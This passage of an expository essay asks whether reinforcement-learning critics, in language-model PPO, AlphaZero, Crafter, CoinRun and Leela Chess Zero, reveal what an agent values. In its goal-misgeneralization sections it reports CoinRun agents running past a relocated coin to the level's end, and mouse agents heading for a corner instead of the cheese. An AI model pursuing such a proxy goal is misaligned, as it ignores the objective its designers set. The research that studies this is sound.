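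Language models allow a cleaner check, because researchers can go back to any point in an answer, let the model finish it many times and count how often it succeeds. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this with 256 continuations per point for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on competition mathematics. The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the measured success rate was below two thirds for most of training and reached about 65% by the end. The errors were larger later in a solution. The researchers suspect that the critic had memorised how solutions typically begin and could not accurately evaluate the more varied later steps.

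They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the one-in-five accuracy of random guessing. The critic still accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, so a standard check would have missed the problem. It could do that largely by separating easy problems from hard ones. Choosing the next step requires comparing steps within one problem, where most barely change the chance of success and the differences are hard to learn.

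Wang and colleagues reported a similar weakness in October 2026. They tested critics on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. For each answer, they measured the chance of success at nine points and checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction between points. It did so 50.34% of the time early in training, about the rate expected from guessing, and 45.91% at the last checkpoint. In one solution, the model wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only answer, and its measured chance of success dropped by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

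The training target helps explain these failures. The critic's target is 1 at every token of a right answer and 0 at every token of a wrong one, so the critic has to work out from many different answers which step made the difference. Measurement noise is probably not the main problem, because leaving out the noisiest measurements in a separate comparison with a fixed policy raised the standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

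Wang and colleagues designed a critic that adds up a contribution from each token instead of making a new estimate every time. With the fixed policy, this critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, a seemingly small gain. Models trained with it still scored 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher on mathematics than models trained with ordinary PPO.

These results are strong evidence against reading an ordinary PPO critic as a language model's utility function. Choosing reasoning steps by the critic's estimates would be almost the same as choosing at random. Yet ordinary PPO, which trains the policy alongside this critic, raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 23.1% to 37.5%. The critic's scores therefore contain little of whatever the model learned about good reasoning steps.

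### Training without a critic

A critic also adds substantially to the resources needed to train a language model. Lambert counts it as a fourth model in the PPO setup, alongside the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues put its memory use at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that a critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Their method gets the baseline from the policy's internal activations instead.

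Since the baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the particular answer, the developer can sample several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward, which takes less compute than training a critic. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and three of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.375, so a correct answer is 0.625 above it and a wrong answer is 0.375 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.48, giving advantages of roughly +1.29 and −0.77. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

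This average isn't quite independent of the answer, because it includes the answer's own reward. The RLOO method leaves that reward out. The baseline is then 2/7 for a correct answer and 3/7 for a wrong one, which gives advantages of 0.714 and −0.429. GRPO's advantages, before it divides by the standard deviation, are seven eighths of these, so including the answer's own reward changes the size of the update but not its direction. The division matters more, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Rewards have a small standard deviation on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, so dividing by it scales up the updates from those prompts.

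DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, builds on GRPO and skips prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since those prompts give no training signal. In all three methods, the baseline is an average that the algorithm discards after the update, and no network learns to predict value.

Many of the best-known open models of 2025 and 2026 were trained this way. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. For the DeepSeek-V4 series, DeepSeek says it trained separate specialist models with GRPO, then merged them by training a single model to imitate them. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team used a variant called GSPO for its later Qwen3 models and another, SAPO, for the image-reading Qwen3-VL. MiniMax introduced a variant called CISPO with its M1 model, according to *APPO* (2026).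 These variants keep the group average and mainly change how far an update can move the policy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names PPO as the main algorithm behind GPT-4 and Claude, and GRPO as the dominant choice for reasoning models. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their closed models now, so it is unclear whether their latest models had a critic in training.

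Critics may also be coming back. Giving every token the same advantage is crude, especially in long tasks. An agent that works for hours and makes one fatal mistake near the end would receive the same penalty for every step. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between group methods, which are simpler, and critics, which give denser feedback but introduce instabilities.

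BestHub's *Is GRPO Obsolete?*, a secondhand account, reports that Z.ai dropped GRPO when training its GLM-5.2 model, and argues that PPO with a critic is regaining importance for long agent tasks with rare rewards. Shan, Zhong and colleagues, in *Bringing Value Models Back*, think critics have been hard to train partly because they must produce their estimate in one shot, and they propose critics that generate text instead. If critics improve, a future critic's estimates could match its policy's choices much better than those measured so far. Developers could still delete such a critic after training without changing any of the agent's answers.

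### Actors that learn to maximise Q

In PPO the critic only supplies a number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells programmers to treat the advantage as a fixed weight on the policy update, and lists accidentally letting the policy's gradient flow into the value network as a common bug. Deterministic actor-critic methods, such as DDPG and TD3, send a gradient through the critic on purpose. They are mainly for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. The actor outputs an action μ(s), the critic estimates Q(s, μ(s)), and the algorithm asks which way to change the action to raise that estimate:

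∇J ≈ E[∇ₐQ(s,a) · ∇μ(s)], with ∇ₐQ taken at a = μ(s).

The critic's parameters stay fixed during this step, and the actor climbs the critic's output.

Errors in the critic's estimates can now change which action the actor settles on. Suppose the best wheel setting is 0.5, with a true return of 1 − (a − 0.5)², but the critic has learned 1 − (a − 0.8)². The actor will settle on 0.8. If the critic had instead overestimated every action by 10, the actor would still settle on 0.5, because adding a constant, as reward shaping does, doesn't move the peak. Errors in the differences between actions don't average out with more samples, and an actor that searches for high estimates tends to find actions whose returns the critic overestimates. TD3 therefore trains two critics and learns from the lower of the two estimates.

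Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards the actor for varying its choices. The actor maximises the expected value of Q(s,a) − α ln π(a|s), where α sets the weight on variety. The best policy for a given critic picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). This is the noisy agent from the previous section, with β = 1/α, so the odds of its choosing one action over another determine the gap between their Q-values. If SAC's training succeeds, the critic therefore summarises well how the policy ranks actions in a familiar state.

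Among algorithms that don't need a critic at run time, this is the strongest case for treating the critic as the agent's utility function, because the actor has learned to maximise the critic's output, mistakes included. But the finished robot runs only the actor, so reversing every number in the critic after training would not change what the robot does. The two networks may also disagree in situations unlike those in training.

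### Scores that choose actions

Deep Q-learning has no separate actor. The network takes in a state, such as the screen of an Atari game, and outputs a Q-value for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. DeepMind used it to learn dozens of Atari games in the mid-2010s. Without the Q-values, the agent has no way to choose actions, and changing them has predictable effects. If the value of "left" is raised above the others, the agent goes left. The Q-values also match the agent's choices in unfamiliar situations, because nothing else in the system selects actions. However, they are still forecasts of reward, and adding the same constant to every action's Q-value in a state still leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

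AlphaZero's value head affects both the program's play and its training. The search relies on the value head, so it directly affects which move the program plays. It also shapes the policy head, which is trained to imitate the results of the search, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note. If the value head were removed after training, the policy head could still propose moves, and those proposals would reflect some of what the value head contributed. But the program could no longer check them and would sometimes play differently.

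Training the value head also changes the shared body of the network, and therefore the features available to the policy head. The same is true of any PPO agent whose actor and critic share a network. This influence is in the weights by the time training ends, so removing the value head afterwards does not change the policy head's output.

| Algorithm | Role in training | Role at run time | Does deleting the score change what the finished agent does? |
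|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline, PPO with λ = 1 | Reduces noise, and its errors mostly average out | None | No |
| PPO with λ below 1 | Also replaces part of the return, so its errors bias the policy | None | No |
| DDPG, TD3, SAC | Supplies the Q-values that the actor learns to maximise | None | No |
| Deep Q-learning | The Q-network is the only thing the algorithm trains | Picks every action | Yes, nothing is left to choose actions |
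| AlphaZero | Guides the search that the policy head imitates | Judges positions during the search | Yes, though the policy head can still propose moves |
| GRPO, RLOO, DAPO | No learned value estimate, only a group average | None | There is nothing to delete |

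## What do learned value functions turn out to track?

A critic may be informative about an agent even if developers can delete the critic without changing the agent. The critic and the policy learned from the same experiences and rewards, so the agent might seek out the situations that the critic rates highly. Several studies have identified which features of a situation raise or lower a value estimate, but fewer have checked whether the policy responds to the same features.

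### Changing one thing at a time

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic of a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers wood, stone and iron, makes tools, fights zombies and eventually looks for a diamond. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. Its health drains when it runs out of food, water or energy, and the episode ends when its health reaches zero. The agent has no memory and sees only its surroundings, its inventory and its condition.

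The researchers froze the network after 10 billion steps of training and edited its input. Crafter can describe each state to the agent in symbols, so they could take away a pickaxe or turn a diamond into stone without changing anything else. For each edit, they ranked the resulting states as someone who knows the rules would, then counted how often the critic's estimates matched that ranking.

The four variants of the diamond test differed in whether a diamond was in view and whether the agent had an iron pickaxe. The agent can only collect a diamond if it has the pickaxe, so the state with both should have the highest value. A critic that had merely learned to associate diamonds with reward would also give a high value to a diamond the agent couldn't mine.

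| What the researchers varied | Expected order | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view, thirst, health | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and weak | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Cow in view, hunger, health | A cow adds most when the agent is hungry and weak | 9,692 | 83.2% |
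| Inventory from early or late in the episode | Late inventory lowers the value of both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% |

Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time on the diamond and iron tests and 50% of the time on the plant test, so the critic has clearly learned which tool goes with which material. The results show that it can recognise a reward one step away, which is narrower than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that it contains an implicit model of the world. The diamond, iron and plant states all come from the moment just before the agent succeeded. In the diamond test, for instance, the agent was already facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory. The tests therefore don't show whether the critic can work out the value of a diamond on the far side of the map. All the results also come from a single training run.

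For each achievement, the critic's orderings became more reliable as the agent got better at collecting it. This is consistent with the critic predicting the current policy's return, since a diamond adds nothing to the expected return of an agent that never mines one.

The researchers edited only the critic's input. They did not check whether the policy stops trying to mine the diamond when the pickaxe disappears, so the success rates provide no evidence for the causal test of whether the agent's choices depend on the score.

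### Values that fall as the agent succeeds

The critic's estimates are high at the start of an episode, drop quickly as the agent collects achievements, and then stay close to zero. In one episode, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed very low until a diamond came into view around step 610.

A good forecast of remaining reward has to behave this way. Suppose the agent is about to earn 1 for making a pickaxe and then expects a further 5. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, the value is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 before it makes the pickaxe and 5 afterwards. If we read these numbers as utilities, the agent is worse off with the pickaxe, just as the agent in the key-and-door example was with the door open. Yet this agent made a stone pickaxe in 100% of evaluation episodes. The critic therefore fails the ranking test, most clearly when the agent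 does well.

The agent has no memory to keep count of its achievements, so the critic seems to use the inventory instead. When Naderi and colleagues put an inventory from late in an episode into an early scene, the critic's value estimate usually fell. This shortcut works in ordinary play, where the agent has made its own tools. But under Crafter's rules, an agent that was given the same tools could still earn the rewards for making them, and the critic would probably underestimate its future reward. The shortcut can also outweigh the rules the critic has learned. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

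Of 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent walking into lava, which kills it instantly. Just before the agent stepped in, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of these cases, and food, water or energy was at 2 or less out of 9 in 99.2%.

The reward function is enough to explain this, though the paper describes it in terms of depression and suicide. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas an agent that starves from full health loses 0.1 reward for each of nine health points. Even a temporary injury is a net loss. If the agent loses a point of health now and regains it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once the agent has completed most of the achievements, ending the episode can be its best remaining option.

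When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. This confirms that the reward was responsible, but it doesn't show that the negative estimates caused the behaviour, because the penalty changed what both the critic and the policy learned. The 71.8% would also be easier to interpret if the paper gave the share of negative estimates in other late states.

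Reward shaping gives a further reason not to treat a negative estimate as a wish to stop. Suppose a designer uses a potential of −1 for every state in which the agent is alive and 0 for the end of the episode. The agent then gets a bonus of 0.01 for each ordinary step and 1 for the last one. Shaping of this kind does not change the best policy, but here it adds 1 to the value of every state in which the agent is alive. An estimate of −0.05 becomes 0.95 and the agent still walks into the lava, so even the sign of a critic's output fails the uniqueness test.

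### Material, mobility and the chance of winning

Value estimates can also rise with success. In chess, AlphaZero gets its only reward at the end of the game, so its value head's output rises towards +1 as a win approaches. This output looks much more like a measure of how good the position is than the Crafter critic's does, but both are the same kind of forecast, and they behave differently because the rewards arrive at different times.

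McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how this estimate develops over a million training steps. For each of many saved versions of the network, they tried to predict the value head's output v from a short list of human chess concepts c₁, c₂ and so on:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1, and the weights w show how strongly each concept predicts the estimate. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000.

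"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicted the value head's output using only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook about five. The paper then used broader concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Material began to predict the value head's output at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from around 32,000.

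AlphaZero's play changed in a similar order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. In his view, the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one mainly because it handled material better, and the 64,000-step version improved on king safety. But the policy head, which AlphaZero's search also uses, was changing too. Its preference for standard opening moves emerged between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The match between the weights and the style of play therefore doesn't show how much the value head contributed.

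McGrath and colleagues say that their methods measure correlation, not causation, and that interventions are difficult in chess. For example, a researcher can't remove a queen that is shielding its king from attack without also putting the king in check. Editing the network's activations directly avoids that problem, but it may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play, and the later layers may not handle them sensibly.

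A close fit wouldn't make these concepts AlphaZero's goals either. Extra material predicts a win only because it usually helps to bring one about, so the weights describe means to winning, like the key in the key-and-door example. Human concepts also don't fully describe what AlphaZero has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human games. The researchers also extracted new concepts from the network, and four top grandmasters then studied them.

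### Why explaining a forecast doesn't explain a choice

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the features that influence a value estimate can be quite different from those that influence an agent's behaviour. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to a prediction, they measure how much revealing one feature changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

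One of their examples is a small grid where going north is always best. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the top gives 10. The value of going north is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. Someone who doesn't know where the agent is would predict 8.5. Learning that it's in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north in every row, and from the bottom row it would still get a total reward of 8 if it couldn't see which row it was in.

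A feature can also determine an agent's action without affecting its value function. When a perfect player of noughts and crosses faces an opponent who never loses, every game ends in a draw, so every position has a value of 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. If the opponent has two in a row, those two squares determine where the player must move, but an explanation of the value function would leave them out.

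Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a self-driving car that follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. The distances still help predict how long the trip will take, so a critic trained on the car's journeys could rely on them heavily. Someone who read the critic as the car's utility function would then wrongly conclude that the distances influence the car's decisions.

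These are toy problems with exact answers, so they show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) provides a case from trained networks. Its PPO agents searched a simulated field for food and avoided poison, and the reward at every moment was how full the agent was. Some agents had a memory, some had a direct reading of their own fullness, and some had both or neither.

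All the agents had the same reward, but their critics tracked different things. In agents with neither a memory nor a fullness reading, the critic's estimates followed the time until the next meal and were unrelated to fullness, which these agents could not determine. In agents with the reading but no memory, fullness and the time until the next meal together explained about three quarters of the variation in the estimates.

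Fullness also predicted the estimates of agents with a memory but no direct reading of it, so these agents had evidently learned to track it. Agents with a direct reading used it to avoid waste, often pausing in front of food until they were hungry enough to benefit from all of it. Memory-only agents wasted more food than agents with neither. Their policy and critic were both simple linear functions of the same internal state, so the policy had access to information about fullness, but they didn't eat as carefully as agents with a direct reading. Sokoloski and colleagues observed their agents but did not edit the networks to see what each policy was using.

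### Editing what the agent sees

An experiment in CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, did change the agent's behaviour. The player runs and jumps past moving enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, and the only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin.

For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps. The agent has no memory and chooses each action from a single small image. Its critic is a value head on the same network as the policy. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value is essentially the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes.

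The researchers traced this estimate back to objects on the screen using integrated gradients. This method gradually scales up the activations in a hidden layer from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the whole layer at zero. Coins mostly pushed the estimate up, while buzzsaws and enemies mostly pushed it down.

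The method also explained some of the critic's mistakes. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and once dropped from 94% to 85% because it mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

To check these explanations, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. They identified the pattern of activations v that corresponded to buzzsaws and changed the next layer's weights to ignore it, using the matrix

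P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

which deletes the part of any activation that lies along v and keeps the rest. They did the same for enemies moving left, then tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed by hitting each kind of obstacle.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
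| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. The agent edited to ignore buzzsaws hit them about 34 times as often as the original agent and was no worse at anything else. It still did much better than the original did when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

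This is good evidence that the policy uses features a researcher can find by studying the value estimate, but not that it uses the estimate itself. The edit changed a layer that feeds both heads, so it removed information from the policy directly. The value and the nine action scores are separate outputs of the last layer, so reversing the value alone would not change the agent's play.

What the critic tracked also depended on how varied the training levels were. When Hilton and colleagues trained another agent on only 100 levels, its value estimate relied on irrelevant background objects and rose smoothly through each level, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps were left. This agent finished over 99.9% of its training levels but only about 62% of new ones. On the training levels alone, its critic would have seemed to predict success very well.

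Even in varied levels, some features always appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The totals differ only when the coin and wall appear separately, so the transfer test would require separating them, for example by moving the coin.

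### A value head that disagrees with its policy

Chess networks let researchers compare a value head and a policy head on the same choice. Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine trained by AlphaZero's method, has a policy head that plays well even without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the network represents future moves internally. When they replaced some of the activations behind these representations with ones from a slightly different position, the network's choice of move changed drastically. This is causal evidence for look-ahead in the policy, but not for what the value head's output tracks.

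In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" using the same network. In these positions, the policy head would choose the winning move if it received the activations from one of the middle layers, but the network's final output favours another move. The winning move usually involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead.

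In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head estimates a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head chose. If the value head were the policy's utility function, the policy head should have played the sacrifice.

The researchers selected positions in which the policy head fails, so this result doesn't mean that the heads disagree about 97% of all chess moves. The value head also has an easier task, since it evaluates the board after each move has been made. The full engine would usually avoid the mistake, because its search puts almost all of its weight on the correct move.

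Sandmann and colleagues also intervened on the policy's choices. They had noticed that the network's late layers increasingly favour safe play, so they steered it away from concepts such as king safety. The network then found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The policy's choices had reflected a preference for safety that did not show in the value head's ranking of the two moves.

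## Do the critic and the policy pursue the same thing?

Leela's two heads disagree about positions that could arise in ordinary chess games. The transfer test concerns situations outside training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reports the most direct experiment of that kind. The experiment separated the coin from the end of the level in CoinRun, then compared where the policy went with what the critic predicted.

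### Moving the coin

The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The policy and the critic were two heads on one shared network, which took one image at a time as input and had no memory.

They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to use them for something other than the training reward. Running to the end and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the agents had no reason to learn to go for the coin instead. When just 2% of the training levels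 had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often.

To see what the critic had learned, the researchers averaged its estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Discounting explains little of that rise. With the γ of 0.999 used here, an agent that is 35 steps from the coin and certain to reach it has a value of 10 × 0.999³⁵, or about 9.7, compared with 10 for one about to touch it. The rest of the rise probably reflects the risk of dying earlier in the level, since an agent at the end has already survived the enemies and pits. High estimates at the end of the level were accurate as long as the coin was also there.

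The critic may not have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues also computed how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output. The coin sometimes stood out, though the end wall stood out at least as much.

### Walking through the wall

So far the policy and the critic seem to agree, since both treat the end of the level like the coin. To test whether they pursue different things, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, around step 35 in a typical episode, and lower beyond it.

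Three candidate utility functions make different predictions here:

| What the agent would want | If the coin is elsewhere | If the end wall is permeable | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be at the coin | Go to the coin | Go wherever the coin is | Neither |
| To be next to the end wall | Run past the coin to the wall | Stop at the wall or come back to it | The critic's estimates |
| To be as far right as possible | Run past the coin to the wall | Keep going through the wall | The policy's behaviour |

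Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy learned "move right" as a substitute for the coin, while the critic learned "move to the wall". They attribute this to different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to settle on one pattern when several fit the training data equally well. They also warn that a policy could learn a substitute even if its critic had learned the true value function.

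The critic fails the transfer test here. Someone who used its estimates as the agent's utility function would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and that prediction would have been wrong in all 114 cases.

### Does the drop show a different goal?

It is harder to establish that the critic and the policy were pursuing different things. The second row of the table assumes that an agent that wants to reach the wall also wants to stay there. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned goal differently, as a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end for the first time. An agent with that goal has nothing left to gain once it arrives, so it loses nothing by walking on. A perfect critic's output for the same goal would peak just before the agent arrived and drop to zero afterwards, as it does in the key-and-door example when the door opens. A policy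 and a critic that had both learned this goal could therefore produce the pattern that Langosco and colleagues observed. The goal doesn't explain why the agent always continued to the right, but a habit of moving right would.

The estimates beyond the wall may also mean very little. Episodes in training ended at the coin, so no agent had been past the wall and the critic was never trained on such scenes. It could output a low number there without having learned that the place was bad. And if there was no coin further right, the policy was going to earn nothing on either side of the wall, so the low estimate was more accurate and the high estimate before the wall was the mistake.

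The measurements on language models showed that critics make large errors even in familiar situations. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal from there, so they could check the critic against the true values. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. In language models, they found that critics' estimates stayed fairly flat through an answer while the measured chance of success rose or fell sharply.

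They attribute this partly to the critic having the same target at every token of an answer. If the target is 1 and the critic outputs 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second, its mean squared error is 0.34. A constant output of 0.5 has the same average but an error of 0.25. Training on any one answer therefore pushes the critic towards flat estimates, although across enough answers the true success rates would still give the lowest error. Training the critic at only three widely spaced points per answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on how far through the answer Li and colleagues measured it.

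Langosco and colleagues describe the policy as learning to optimise the critic's value estimates, and they expected a policy consistent with its critic to stay at the wall. That would be reasonable for DDPG, which trains the actor to maximise the critic's output, but a PPO policy never learns to seek out states because their value estimates are high.

The critic's estimates did affect training in this experiment. With λ at 0.95, a coin 35 steps away has a weight of only (0.999 × 0.95)³⁵, or about 0.16, in the advantage. The agents must have learned their early moves largely from changes in the critic's estimates, which rose towards the right in ordinary levels. So the critic probably helped train the policy to move right. The finished policy kept moving right even where the critic's estimates fell, because it doesn't use them to choose actions.

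A sharper test would put the end wall to the agent's left and check whether the agent turns round when the critic's estimate rises in that direction.

In another of the games, the critic might have predicted the policy's mistake. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key and gives a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key led to another reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An accurate critic's estimate would have risen with each key in training, so someone reading it as a utility function might have expected the agents to collect keys they didn't need. But Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun.

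### Which half of the result others have repeated

Armstrong and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small advantage may just come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Because the wall is solid, this behaviour fits both an agent trying to reach the wall and one trying to move right.

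In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of failure in grid mazes. A simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner. With ordinary PPO training, it kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training levels. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough. They attribute the failure to the small effect of rare exceptions on the agent's average return. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels and the maximum return per level is 1, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Training that deliberately picked levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible return usually worked better.

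Both papers report only what the policies did, and the Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues tested only the critic. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the permeable-wall experiment or the 950-image comparison, so the evidence that the critic and policy pursue different things in CoinRun comes from a single paper.

### What each one needs to know

Other experiments give good reason to expect such splits. The critic is trained to predict returns and the policy to choose good actions, and these tasks often need different information.

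*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of Ninja, a game from the same Procgen collection as CoinRun. Both levels open with essentially the same scene, and the agent should go right in both. But a typical agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 at the end makes the opening scene worth about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The only visible clue to this difference is the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. A critic can therefore reduce its error by learning that scenes with black backgrounds have higher value, but the policy doesn't need this to choose the right action.

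Some critics do seem to memorise such clues. Raileanu and Fergus trained a PPO agent on 200 levels of Ninja, and its value estimates rose steadily through a level, as did those of the CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues trained on 100 levels. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference in information directly. They trained PPO agents on Procgen games, with either one shared network or separate networks for the policy and critic. They estimated the *mutual information* between each network's internal features and various facts about the game, which is how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the fact. The table shows how using separate networks changed these amounts.

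| Fact about the game | Policy's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became much more informative about the particular level and how the game unfolds, while the policy's became more informative about actions. The policy's features also became more informative about value (second row), which is surprising because nothing trained the separate policy network to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues traced this increase to the agent's experience. The critic's advantages had steered the policy towards situations whose images contain more information about value. The policy network didn't extract a noticeably larger share of that information,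 so the critic hadn't passed on its own way of processing the images.

They also show that a perfect critic's features can be useless for acting. For example, an inspector on an assembly line earns a reward of 1 for each good part accepted or defective part rejected. With three parts left, a perfect inspector can expect to earn 3, whether the next part is good or defective. A network that keeps only the information needed to predict this number therefore discards whether the part is defective, which the inspector needs to know. If accepting a defective part ends the episode, the best policy that relies on those features is to reject everything.

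The most recent evidence is *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which gave the critic, but not the policy, the identity of the current training level. The better of its two designs raised average normalised return on unseen levels by 40.8% across all 16 Procgen games.

A small example shows why this helps. An agent chooses among three actions without knowing whether its environment is easy or hard, which are equally likely. The actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is always best. If the agent chooses at random, the average reward is 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one. A critic that can't tell the environments apart outputs 0.5.

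| Sampled action | Reward | Advantage with one shared estimate | Advantage with an estimate for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action, easy environment | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Best action, hard environment | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

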